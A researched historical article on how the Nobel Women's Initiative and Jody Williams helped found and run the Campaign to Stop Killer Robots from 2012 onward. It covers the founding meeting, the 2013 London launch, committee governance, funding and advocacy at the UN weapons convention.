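# The Nobel Women's Initiative and the founding of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

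## From the landmine campaign to the founding meeting of October 2012

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. Seven organisations agreed to create it at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. One was the Nobel Women's Initiative, an advocacy group formed in 2006 by six women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Initiative helped lead the coalition until the end of 2020, chiefly through Jody Williams, an American campaigner who shared the 1997 peace prize for her work against landmines.

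A fully autonomous weapon, which campaigners call a "killer robot", is one that, once activated, would select and attack targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone is not fully autonomous, because an operator, who may be thousands of kilometres away, watches the target on a screen and decides when to fire. Steve Goose, then director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, explained in a November 2012 interview, transcribed in Truthout's *Killer Robots*, that programmers would have to fix a fully autonomous weapon's choices in advance, and the machine would then apply them to whatever its sensors detected. Goose placed a Samsung sentry system just short of full autonomy because a human could still override it, though he doubted that anyone would. No fully autonomous weapon existed yet, and he said most roboticists expected one to take ten to thirty years. The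 coalition therefore asked for a preemptive ban, which states agree before a weapon is in use.

Six winners of the Nobel Peace Prize founded the Nobel Women's Initiative, based in Ottawa, in 2006: Shirin Ebadi of Iran, Wangari Maathai of Kenya, Rigoberta Menchú of Guatemala, Mairead Maguire and Betty Williams of Northern Ireland, and Jody Williams, who was its chair by 2012. Aung San Suu Kyi, the only other living woman who had won the prize, was then under house arrest in Burma and became an honorary member in 2010. The group's first conference, in 2007, was about women, conflict and security in the Middle East. According to a profile in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the press release for the coalition's public launch, the Initiative uses the prestige of the prize and of the laureates to "magnify the power and visibility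 of women" who work for peace, justice and equality. This method depends on public attention and requires no technical knowledge of weapons. The only work on autonomous weapons listed in the profile is an article Williams wrote in 2011.

### The landmine campaign as a model

Williams's standing in disarmament came from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) traces a line of weapons campaigns back to it. Bobby Muller of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation hired Williams in 1991 to organise an international effort, and in October 1992 six NGOs, including Human Rights Watch, met in New York to form a steering committee. The campaign secured a treaty banning landmines five years later.

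In *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, Williams (1999) gave her own explanation of the campaign's success. The campaign had no secretariat or central office. Independent organisations shared one goal, met regularly to plan joint actions, and otherwise did whatever suited their own mandate and country. Mines disrupted the aid, medical and refugee work that many of them already did, and this first-hand experience gave them credibility with governments. They made one simple demand, a complete ban. In October 1996 Canada challenged other governments to negotiate a ban treaty within a year, outside the usual diplomatic channels, and in December 1997, by Williams's count, 121 governments signed it in Ottawa. She stressed that the negotiators had not worked by consensus, a rule that in her view would have severely weakened the text.

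Several of the people who later organised against killer robots had learned to campaign in the landmine campaign. A photograph from the treaty negotiations in Oslo in September 1997 shows Williams, Goose and Mary Wareham working on responses to the draft. Wareham, a New Zealander, helped Williams coordinate the campaign in 1996 and 1997, according to Human Rights Watch, which she joined in 1998. Goose chaired the landmine campaign from 1997. He and Williams are married, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen note. Others came from the sister campaign against cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bomblets. Thomas Nash had coordinated that campaign and Richard Moyes had co-chaired it before the two founded Article 36, a British organisation, in 2011.

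The landmine model only partly suited the new campaign. Landmine campaigners could show governments people whom mines had maimed. Laura Boillot, a campaigner at Article 36, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen in 2017 that "we can't do that with killer robots because these weapons haven't been used". The campaign had to rely on roboticists' forecasts and lawyers' arguments instead of evidence from the field. Wareham treated the absence of victims as a reason to act. In an interview for SafeGround's *Stay in Command* (2020), she recalled that mines had killed or maimed hundreds of thousands of people before states banned them, and said that the new campaign offered a chance to act before the weapons did harm. The campaign also had a precedent in the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted after an effort led by Human Rights Watch and before any army had used the weapons in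 war.

### Calls for a ban before the coalition

The earliest pressure came from academics. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began urging states to negotiate a code of conduct on robotic weapons. In 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe ICRAC's initial aim as regulation. But Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who followed the issue from 2007, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that at a 2010 meeting in Berlin ICRAC had proposed a norm against deploying autonomous weapons. By the campaign's launch in 2013, ICRAC supported a ban on armed robots with autonomous targeting.

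Williams made her own call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in April 2011, in the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics*. Later campaign documents cite the article for that call, but *Borderless Battlefield* (Williams, 2011) is mainly about remotely piloted drones and the CIA's secret killing programme. Williams counted 222 reported strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and January 2011, cited an estimate that 21 per cent of the dead were not militants, and argued that killing suspects far from any battlefield broke international law.

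Williams's article discusses autonomous weapons only in a short section near the end. She asked what law could control a robot whose behaviour nobody could fully predict, and whether a military tribunal would try a machine for a war crime. She also warned that companies pursuing defence contracts were setting policy and that an arms race had already begun. An ethics professor at the US Naval Academy had recommended better information and oversight for the officials who decide on unmanned systems. Williams thought this too weak for fully autonomous weapons, which she said "should be banned outright" before they reached the world market. She addressed much of the article to the American public and asked for open debate. She did not propose a coalition or say what kind of legal instrument should contain the ban.

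A month later, in May 2011, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, now PAX, published *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?*, a report on the debate over drones and robots in warfare. The campaign's launch press release lists the report among the organisation's credentials but does not describe it as calling for a ban. Article 36 called for a ban in 2012, on 5 March according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, or in April according to Carpenter. Both accounts identify it as the first NGO to suggest an outright ban.

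Human Rights Watch moved more slowly. Wareham told Collective 20, a writers' group that interviewed her in 2020, that her division had listed autonomous weapons as a concern for years but lacked the money and time to work on them. The subject appeared in an internal planning memo in October 2011, and staff then passed the memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency", as Wareham put it to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen.

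### The meeting of 19 October 2012

Human Rights Watch called the meeting. In her 2021 farewell essay, *Passing the Baton*, Wareham recalled that it invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence. They found they shared a worry about weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, and they agreed to start a campaign for a preemptive ban. In her 2017 interview, she said the organisations at the meeting made themselves the steering committee that would lead the campaign, and planned to invite other NGOs to endorse the goal afterwards. They had no funds, staff or website.

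The fullest list of participants comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*, a retrospective on the coalition's first year. It names seven organisations:

- the International Committee for Robot Arms Control
- Article 36
- Human Rights Watch
- IKV Pax Christi
- Mines Action Canada, a coalition of Canadian NGOs and a partner in the landmine campaign
- the Nobel Women's Initiative
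- the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which work for the elimination of weapons of mass destruction

Association for Aid and Relief Japan and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) joined the steering committee soon afterwards, bringing it to nine members by the public launch in April 2013.

Later writers have used the word "founding" more loosely. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen call WILPF a founding member of the steering committee, although it was not among the seven. They also date the founding meeting to 17 November 2012 and list a different seven. Their list includes Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Mines Action Canada and PAX, but replaces ICRAC, Pugwash and the Nobel Women's Initiative with Facing Finance, Peace Movement Aotearoa and a Latin American human security network. The campaign's version is safer to rely on because its press release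 gave the October date and the number seven only six months after the event, and its statement to a United Nations committee in October 2015 marked the third anniversary that month. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen may have confused the founding with a second gathering in November, but their text neither confirms this nor rules it out.

### "Losing Humanity"

On 19 November 2012, a month after the meeting, Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The campaign describes it as the first detailed NGO report on fully autonomous weapons, and Carpenter called it the first comprehensive one. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at both institutions, wrote it. Goose edited the text and Williams commented on it at length, according to Wareham's 2017 interview. Wareham also credited Williams with coining the term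 "killer robots", but Sparrow had used it as the title of a philosophy article in 2007.

The report classifies weapons by how much control a human has over them. With a human "in the loop", a person gives the order to fire; with a human "on the loop", the machine can act but a person supervises and can stop it; with the human "out of the loop", the machine acts without either check. The report's legal argument concerns the third category. The laws of war require an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and the report argues that both tasks require human judgement. It calls for an international treaty and national laws. In Carpenter's reading, the earlier debate had mixed autonomous weapons with drones and ranged over many objections, and the report sharpened it by concentrating on the protection of civilians, the concern most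 likely to get the attention of military lawyers. Two days after the report appeared, the US Department of Defense issued its first public policy on autonomy in weapons.

On 20 November, Goose and Williams presented the case together on the American news programme Democracy Now! (2012). The presenter played them a counter-argument from Tom Standage, an editor at *The Economist*, who said that robot soldiers would feel no anger or excitement and that their makers could program them not to commit war crimes. Williams answered that a robot would also lack the compassion that sometimes leads a soldier to hold fire, and that a country whose own troops faced no danger would go to war more easily. Goose said that removing soldiers from the battlefield would shift the burden of war onto civilians. Williams named the Nobel Women's Initiative and Human Rights Watch as organisations willing to oppose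 such weapons, and promised "a very similar campaign" to the one against landmines. She spoke of the steering committee as not yet created. Seven organisations had already agreed to form it, so she may have been thinking of the search for further members.

### Who started it

Wareham recalls Human Rights Watch as central, both as convener and as author of the first major report. Carpenter's research supports that view and offers an explanation. She argues that a few well-connected organisations decide which causes a field takes seriously, and that a new cause makes no progress until one of them adopts it. In a preview of her book *"Lost" Causes* on Duck of Minerva, she wrote that academics had warned about autonomous weapons from 2004 and that disarmament groups had ignored them for more than seven years. One campaigner told her in 2009: "You don't need a norm for science fiction." In her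 account, disarmament groups grew more interested after Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the Red Cross's international committee, spoke about such weapons late in 2011, and their interest rose faster once *Losing Humanity* came out. By her count, nine organisations had joined the steering committee within a month of the report.

According to the campaign's own chronology, seven of the nine had committed themselves a month before the report was published, so it cannot have drawn them in. Carpenter's larger claim about Human Rights Watch's influence could still be right, because the organization had called the October meeting.

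Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen dispute the larger claim too. They point out that the Red Cross president also spoke of possible humanitarian advantages of automated weapons and did not ask for a ban. In their view, Article 36 acted first, in March 2012, and Human Rights Watch hurried to follow so that it would keep control of how campaigners framed the issue. They think the initiative really came from a small circle of professionals who had worked together since the landmine campaign and carried causes from one organisation to another. The shared careers of Williams, Goose, Wareham, Nash and Moyes fit this account well. The evidence that Human Rights Watch was racing Article 36 is weaker. Human Rights Watch's planning memo predates Article 36's call by five months, and Wareham attributed the delay to a shortage of resources.

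Accounts of the roboticists' part also differ. Wareham said in 2020 that they "came to us in the very early days", but in 2017 she had said that her colleagues first talked to old partners from the cluster munitions campaign and only later invited Sharkey. Both may be true, since according to Carpenter, Human Rights Watch had turned the academics away at least once before it changed its position.

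None of these accounts explains what the Nobel Women's Initiative did to bring about the coalition. The campaign's histories of the October meeting list organisations but not people, so they do not show who represented the Initiative or what that person proposed. Carpenter's two blog posts do not mention the Initiative, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen mention it only as Williams's affiliation and as a member of the committee at the launch. Credit has gone to Williams personally. Wareham called her "a key proponent" of the campaign, an author's note in *Killer Robots* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs) calls her "a co-founder", and a 2015 Democracy Now! headline reads *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found that some organisations with prominent individuals on the steering committee, such as WILPF and Article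 36, put few resources of their own into the work, but they did not examine whether this was true of the Initiative.

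## The London launch of April 2013 and who did what

The campaign became public on 24 February 2013, when the Observer reported that academics, pressure groups and Nobel laureates would launch it in Britain in April. The Independent, Wired and several British tabloids took up the story, according to ICRAC's *Killer robots must be stopped, say campaigners*. The next day the American news site Common Dreams quoted Williams as saying that the six laureates in the Nobel Women's Initiative "fully support the call for an international treaty". She was now speaking for the other laureates as well, whereas in November she had only named the Initiative as an organisation willing to oppose the weapons. None of the other laureates appears among the speakers or participants in London.

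Article 36 organised the London events. Its invitation, *NGO Conference on Killer Robots, London, 22 April 2013* (2013), described the nine leading organisations as an "ad hoc leadership body". By the launch they were calling themselves the steering committee.

### The conference of 22 April

Campaigners met for a day at Amnesty International UK's Human Rights Action Centre. In its launch statement the next day, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 60 representatives of 33 NGOs from ten countries. Wareham's *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), published that August, gave the attendance as about 65 campaigners from 30 NGOs. Its list of participants has 58 names from about thirty organisations, including four organisations that were observers and not NGOs, so neither count is exact. Most participants came from British groups. Thirteen of the organisations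 had already joined the campaign, while others, such as Oxfam and Save the Children UK, had not.

Three people opened the conference, each addressing a set question. Williams spoke on why anyone should campaign, Sharkey on what the weapons were, and Goose on why and how states should ban them in advance.

Williams recalled that the landmine campaign had held its first NGO conference in London twenty years earlier. She compared the people who now called autonomous weapons inevitable to those who had called a landmine ban impossible. "They are inevitable only if we sit back and do nothing," she said. By her own account, she was horrified to learn of the weapons while writing about drones and became determined to talk to other NGOs about a campaign, but she gave no dates and named nobody she had approached. Her central objection in the launch statement was that letting machines make life-or-death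 decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". On this view, letting a robot make those decisions would be wrong even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

Sharkey's case depended much more on what machines can do. He said robots could not tell soldiers from civilians or judge whether the civilian harm from an attack was proportionate to its military value. Nobody could hold a robot responsible, and it was unclear whether blame would fall on the commander, the programmer or the company that made the sensors. He also warned of an arms race, noting that 76 countries already had drone technology, and of swarms whose programs would interact unpredictably. Better sensors might solve the first problem, but they would do little about the arms race or about enemies hacking or jamming the machines, a danger he raised in the launch statement.

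Goose repeated the legal argument of *Losing Humanity*, that complying with the laws of war takes human judgement, but he expected the moral argument to "carry the day". He compared people's disbelief at the idea of such weapons with the revulsion that had helped secure the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. He thought the absence of finished weapons both hindered and helped the campaign, because campaigners had few government policies to attack but governments had not yet committed themselves to defending the weapons.

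The hardest objection, which came up in several workshops, was that the technology might improve until robots protected civilians better than soldiers do. Docherty, reporting on the legal workshop, suggested the precautionary answer that states should not wait to find out. Asaro reported that the ethics workshop had found arguments from rights stronger than arguments from consequences, because a machine should not decide to take away a person's right to life. Nash, whose workshop covered opposition to the ban, admitted that it did not always have a "slam-dunk" reply. The objection most weakens the legal argument and Sharkey's point about telling soldiers from civilians. It does not defeat Williams's argument, but that argument does little to persuade someone who does not already share her sense of where the moral line lies.

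Participants also disagreed more about where to draw the line than about the principle of human control. Moyes pointed out that a person who presses a fire button whenever a red light comes on adds little to the decision, but his workshop saw a use for highly autonomous systems that shoot down missiles aimed at ships. The legal workshop thought it was too early to define the weapons. Wareham, reporting on communications, said the campaign would not extend its call to armed drones but would be careful how it spoke about them.

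### The launch on 23 April

Nash chaired a news conference the next morning at the Frontline Club, a London venue for journalists, with Williams, Sharkey and Goose as the speakers. The campaign demanded a preemptive and comprehensive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. States were to adopt it through an international treaty, national laws and other measures. The launch statement gave four main reasons:

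- **Lack of human judgement.** Robots could not understand context well enough to comply with the laws of war.
- **An accountability gap.** It was unclear whether the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer would answer for a robot's actions. Each would have less incentive to protect civilians, and victims might see nobody punished.
- **An arms race.** Once some countries deployed the weapons, others might abandon their restraint. Investment and new military doctrine would then make it hard to change course.
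- **Easier resort to war.** Governments with fewer soldiers at risk might use force more readily, as Williams had argued in November.

All four reasons concern law or consequences. Williams's moral objection comes before them in the statement, as a general belief that humans should not delegate lethal decisions to machines.

The speakers were less consistent about how soon the weapons would arrive. Hoang (2013), in *Campaigners call for ban on "killer robots"*, a Reuters report on the launch, wrote that they could be ready within 20 years, but also quoted Sharkey as saying "I could have you one here in a few days". Sharkey meant a crude machine that would attack without being able to recognise civilians. The day before, Goose had given a range of five to thirty years. The communications workshop had already identified the timescale as a question the campaign needed to answer better.

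Williams was confident of public support. "Normal human beings find it repulsive," she told the BBC, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines*. She expected the fiercest opposition to come from weapons producers, according to *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* (Fortune, 2013). The campaign had no polling at the time to support its view of public opinion, and the research workshop had listed polls as something that could help. A survey of 1,000 Americans that June gave the campaign's view some support. It found that 68 per cent of those with an opinion opposed the weapons, according to a campaign press release reproduced by Mines Action Canada.

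At lunchtime the campaigners moved to Parliament Square, where a talking robot called "David Wreckham" handed out bumper stickers. They then delivered a letter to the prime minister, David Cameron. In the letter, published by Article 36 (2013), eleven organisations asked the government to clarify its position, disclose any development of fully autonomous weapons in the UK, and work for a treaty. Apart from ICRAC, the signatories were all British groups or UK branches. The Initiative did not sign, and the only steering committee members that did were Article 36, ICRAC and Human Rights Watch, through its UK office.

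The last event was a briefing in Parliament that afternoon, described in Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013). A cross-party group of parliamentarians concerned with weapons and the protection of civilians hosted it, and the MP Martin Caton chaired. Lord West, a retired admiral, called the idea of artificial intelligence choosing targets and delivering weapons "quite abhorrent" and wanted to make it illegal worldwide. Lord Harris stressed the difference between drones and fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London* presented both men as new allies. But both had already questioned ministers in March, when West saw "considerable merit" in autonomous defences against missiles and torpedoes, according to Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013). His two positions are compatible, but they leave open which autonomous systems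 a ban should cover, a question that had caused difficulty at Moyes's workshop.

### The British government's answer

A Ministry of Defence spokesman told Reuters that there were "no plans to replace skilled military personnel with fully autonomous systems". The Royal Navy had defences such as Phalanx, a gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, but a human operator oversaw the whole engagement. Lord Astor, a defence minister, had likewise told the House of Lords on 26 March that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and that its weapons would always be under human control.

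In March, Caton had asked whether the government would call for an international ban. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, replied that existing humanitarian law was "sufficient to regulate the use of these weapons". Some scientists held a similar view, according to a BBC report excerpted in War News Updates' *The Rise Of The Killer Robots* (2013).

In an April 2013 paper on UK policy, published for the launch, Article 36 argued that these assurances did not fit the military's own doctrine. In a 2011 document, the Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and reports to a human, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" for the aircraft to fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the controlling system could properly assess the requirements of humanitarian law. But it added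 that distinction and proportionality would be particularly difficult for a machine.

Article 36 also objected that ministers had not defined "human control", so they could claim it even if a person merely launched a weapon that then picked its own targets. The organisation proposed a standard of "meaningful human control" over each individual attack, under which people must have enough information about the target and its surroundings, a human must take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible must be accountable for the result. Article 36 argued that if Britain really intended to keep control of its weapons, it had no reason to resist a treaty that required this. Article 36 identified a real gap in the policy, but ministers did not necessarily contradict themselves, because a government can decide against having a weapon and still doubt that a treaty is necessary.

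In June Burt told the House of Commons that Britain had "no intention of developing" fully autonomous weapons, as Hansard's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) records. Mines Action Canada found some reason for optimism in the debate, because Burt had agreed that such weapons could not meet the requirements of humanitarian law. But Article 36's *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots* summarises a later letter in which he supported international discussion while keeping open the option of developing the technology. The campaign had obtained fuller statements of British policy but had not moved the government towards a ban. In 2024 the government still maintained that existing humanitarian law had no gap on autonomy in weapons.

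### How the nine members divided the work

The launch documents describe clear tasks for some members and almost none for others. The table lists these tasks, including leading workshops, separately from what each member could probably offer based on its earlier work.

| Member | Tasks in the launch documents | Likely contribution, inferred from expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | Coordinator (Wareham); international media contact; membership applications; two principal spokespersons (Goose and Wareham); legal research | Experience of earlier treaty campaigns |
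| Article 36 | Organising the launch; UK media contact; UK policy paper and letter; a principal spokesperson (Nash) | Contacts from the cluster munitions campaign |
| ICRAC | A principal spokesperson (Sharkey); two technical experts (Altmann and Asaro); a scientists' statement | Credibility with roboticists and other academics |
| Nobel Women's Initiative | A principal spokesperson (Williams); a letter from Nobel peace laureates | Public attention and access to other laureates |
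| IKV Pax Christi | Joint leadership of the ethics and communications workshops | Disarmament advocacy in the Netherlands |
| Mines Action Canada | Joint leadership of the workshop on national campaigning | A network of more than 35 Canadian NGOs |
| Association for Aid and Relief Japan | None beyond membership of the committee | Lobbying in Japan, where it had worked for the landmine ban |
| Pugwash | None beyond membership of the committee | Contacts among scientists working on arms control |
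| WILPF | None beyond membership of the committee | An international network of women's peace activists |

Human Rights Watch and Article 36 did most of the organising. In closing the conference, Goose credited it mainly to Wareham and Kate Castenson of Human Rights Watch and Boillot of Article 36. ICRAC sent the largest delegation, nine people, and the Initiative sent only Williams, who gave an opening speech but led no workshop. WILPF is not on the list of participants, though its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will, covered the launch in *Campaigners call for urgent ban on killer robots*. Members without a listed task may still have worked behind the scenes or in their own countries.

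Press reports credited different organisations with the launch. AFP's *Rights group launches campaign to ban 'killer robots'* (2013) attributed the new coalition to Human Rights Watch and mentioned neither Williams nor the Initiative. Its quotations from Goose also appear in Human Rights Watch's launch release (2013), which probably explains the emphasis. *Rage Against The Machines* credited Article 36 but called Williams the "campaign leader". Reuters described her as a Nobel laureate from the campaign and did not name the Initiative. IBTimes UK's *Global Campaign To Stop Killer Robots Launched In London* did name it, in a list of member groups.

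After London, Williams had one ongoing task, a letter from peace laureates that she planned to extend to organisations that had won the prize. The letter gave the Initiative's other members their first direct part in the campaign. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* records that they signed the resulting statement.

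## How the steering committee worked and what the Nobel Women's Initiative did on it, 2013 to 2019

The member organisations agreed on written rules for the steering committee when they launched the campaign in April 2013, and revised them from time to time. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Terms of Reference* (2018) sets out the rules as of that October, some of which were new that year. At least two features date from the launch. Mines Action Canada's press release from the time, *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, describes the committee as the coalition's principal decision-making body, and Wareham wrote in the London conference report that the campaign worked on the understanding that "silence is consent".

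### The rules in 2018

The committee set strategy and policy and approved the budget, fundraising proposals and documents issued in the campaign's name. It also chose its own members, oversaw the staff and decided which NGOs could join the wider coalition. NGOs joined for free by filling in a short form. Companies, think tanks and politicians could endorse the ban but not become members. Under the rules, ordinary member organisations had no vote on the committee's decisions, though the committee promised to consult the relevant ones before changing core policy.

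Committee members tried to reach consensus first. If they failed, they voted, and a simple majority of those present decided. A face-to-face decision also needed a quorum of more than half the committee. The terms of reference give the number of members as ten but list eleven; the quorum is six either way. With six present, four votes were a majority, so in principle four organisations could settle policy for a coalition of about a hundred.

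When the committee made decisions by email, it counted silence as assent. This suited busy organisations on several continents, but it is hard to tell from a decision how many members actively supported it. The rules contain no procedure for resolving objections raised by email.

The committee could put a decision to a vote, whereas a single state could block a decision in the UN forum it was trying to influence. The option of voting also fitted Williams's view, drawn from the landmine treaty, that requiring consensus weakens the result.

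The committee aimed to meet in person twice a year, in April and October, and in 2018 it added a conference call every six weeks. Members could take turns chairing these meetings, but the campaign itself had no chair and the committee had "little interest" in appointing one. The coordinator, Wareham, did much of the routine work. She maintained the budget, made sure someone took notes and, with the staff, recommended which applicants to admit. Human Rights Watch employed her, so it probably had more influence than its single vote gave it.

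Members were unpaid and had to take an active part. If an organisation missed more than three meetings in a row, or did not answer the committee's messages for over six months, the other members would review its position and might ask it to step down. Each member also had to offer relevant expertise, practical experience in work such as fundraising or communications, or staff with time for the campaign. Williams's experience of running a treaty campaign, rather than her public prominence, would have met this requirement.

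Williams was the Initiative's principal representative in 2018, and Liz Bernstein was its second. The campaign's public reports list the committee's members but do not record what each member proposed, how it voted, or whether the committee ever needed to vote. Public sources therefore document the Initiative's advocacy much better than its part in internal decisions.

### New members and new money

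The committee still had nine members in May 2014, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014). By October 2018 Amnesty International and Seguridad Humana en Latinoamérica y el Caribe (SEHLAC) had joined. SEHLAC, a network formed in 2008, coordinates NGO work on armed violence in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its seat went to the Colombian campaign against landmines, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018). The committee wanted more members from the Global South, especially Africa and the Middle East, but no more than a dozen in all, which left room for one more.

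Funding changed the committee's work more than the new members did. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* lists early grants of $25,000 each from the Network for Social Change and the Oak Foundation. Until 2018 the campaign had no staff of its own. Then several anonymous donors gave money through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva, and the campaign raised its whole project budget for 2019, about $1.2 million. In September 2018 Austria became the first government to contribute, giving €6,500.

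The campaign was not legally registered, and the committee considered registration too cumbersome to be a priority. Mines Action Canada, a registered organisation, therefore became its fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing money on its behalf. It signed the agreement with the Swiss foundation, and in April 2018 the committee made Mines Action Canada's director, Paul Hannon, treasurer. Mines Action Canada and the coordinator both had to sign for each payment, and the committee received a financial report every quarter. Human Rights Watch was the fiscal sponsor for charitable giving in the United States.

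The campaign hired a project officer in Ottawa in June 2018, and a media manager in Geneva and a consultant in San Francisco in January 2019. It also began making small grants to campaigners, and these supported 69 projects in 34 countries in the year to March 2019. Membership grew from 68 NGOs in January 2017 to 100 by the end of 2018, and the campaign attributed much of this growth to the grants. The Initiative had no listed role in handling this money, although as a committee member it shared responsibility for approving the budget.

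### The first talks and the laureates' statement

On 15 November 2013 the states in the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty forum in Geneva that decides by consensus, agreed to hold their first talks on autonomous weapons. The mandate was to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in lethal autonomous weapons systems, the diplomats' term for killer robots (Human Rights Watch, 2014). It set up a four-day meeting of experts in May 2014 but did not require states to negotiate a treaty. The French ambassador who chaired the session had deliberately kept the wording broad. Eighteen states responded to the draft, nearly all in favour, and none blocked it.

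In its account of its first year, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots claimed much of the credit for drawing attention to the weapons. The claim is plausible, but the campaign was not working alone. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called for national moratoria in a spring 2013 report, which twenty states discussed at the Human Rights Council that May. Agreeing to talk was also easy for governments. The United States, which did not support a ban, asked for as much time as possible for the discussions.

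The letter from peace laureates that Williams had taken on in London came out on 12 May 2014, the day before the meeting opened. It was a joint statement by fourteen individual laureates and six prize-winning organisations in favour of a preemptive ban. Williams then delivered it in her remarks to the delegates.

The Irish peace group Afri published the text and the original signatures in *Nobel Peace Laureates Call for Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons*. Six of the fourteen individuals who signed belonged to the Initiative: Jody Williams, Maguire, Menchú, Ebadi, and Leymah Gbowee of Liberia and Tawakkol Karman of Yemen, who had both joined since winning the prize in 2011. Archbishop Desmond Tutu also signed, as did four former presidents: Lech Wałęsa of Poland, Óscar Arias of Costa Rica, F. W. de Klerk of South Africa and José Ramos-Horta of Timor-Leste. In June the Campaign to Stop Killer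 Robots reported "more than 20" signatories. By then its list included Betty Williams, another founder of the Initiative, whose name is not on the original list.

The laureates called it "unconscionable" to develop machines that could kill people without human intervention. They described the case for such weapons, which is that robots put no soldiers at risk, do not get tired or scared, and may cost less than crewed systems. In response, they cited *Losing Humanity* and Heyns's report, and repeated the campaign's arguments about the laws of war, accountability and how such weapons could make it easier to go to war. They also complained that the debate had stayed almost entirely among scientists, ethicists, lawyers and soldiers, with virtually no public discussion.

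The statement's arguments were familiar, so its value lay in who signed it. The signatories were less independent of the campaign than their number suggests. Of the six organisations, Pugwash sat on the steering committee, Amnesty had already joined the campaign, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines was where several of the campaign's leaders had gained their experience. The former presidents added more, because they had governed countries and did not come from the usual disarmament groups. Press coverage such as Global News' *Nobel Peace Prize laureates add support to ban on killer robots* highlighted de Klerk and Tutu alongside Williams. The campaign was still citing the twenty laureates to diplomats that November, in its *Statement to the CCW annual meeting, 13-14 November* (2014).

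### Eighteen places and no women

The organisers of the May meeting had invited eighteen expert speakers, none of them women. Williams protested in a *Foreign Policy* article that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reprinted. She wrote that Norway was the only government to object officially. Norway cited UN Security Council Resolution 1325, which urges states to include more women in decisions about peace and security, and pointed out that the campaign's own lunchtime events had a balance of men and women. One of the invited experts joined the campaign's protest.

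According to Williams, officials privately told several men from the campaign that there were "no suitable women to fill the slots". She wrote that in public they suggested campaigners should be pleased that a woman from a government delegation had moderated one of the panels. Article 36's *Remarks on 'No more #ManPanels initiative', 18 Oct 2014* (2014) attributes the claim about suitable women to the UN and the French delegation, which had organised the meeting. It was a weak excuse, given that Sarah Knuckey of New York University's law school compiled a list of women who worked on autonomous weapons, and Bonnie Docherty had written the best-known report on the subject.

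Williams gave two reasons for including women. In *Foreign Policy* she wrote that killer robots were "not a gendered issue", since they would affect men and women alike, and she argued that women had a right to help shape their own security. In an interview with the technology site Motherboard, she also argued that men make weapons and profit from them, and that women bring a discussion of morality that would not otherwise take place. The interviewer doubted this, and the campaign's history supports the doubt, because Sharkey, Asaro and Sparrow, all men, had been making ethical objections for years. Her argument in *Foreign Policy* does not depend on men and women thinking differently.

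Women in the campaign met to discuss a response, and one suggestion was that men should refuse to sit on all-male panels. Article 36 turned this into a public pledge on 19 May, three days after the meeting ended. Article 36's *Against gender discrimination in global policymaking* (2014) explained that a man who signed would ask whether any women were speaking before he accepted an invitation, and would send the organisers names of women they could invite. Goose, Hannon, Moyes, Nash and Asaro signed. Article 36's *Gender discrimination, power and saying no to all-male panels* (2014) rejected the idea that a female moderator was enough. It also answered the complaint that all-female panels must be equally wrong, arguing that discrimination depends on which group holds power.

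Fifty-five men had signed by October. Most came from civil society, so the pledge put little direct pressure on the diplomats and officials who choose speakers at government meetings, and Article 36 still saw all-male panels at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that month. Women also remained a minority in disarmament meetings more widely, at about a third of participants in large meetings and a fifth in smaller ones, according to *Disarmament and gender* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Still, this dispute brought the campaign's work closest to the Initiative's own purpose of making women more visible in peace and security. Williams publicised the problem and Article 36 ran the pledge.

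### Berlin and New York, 2019

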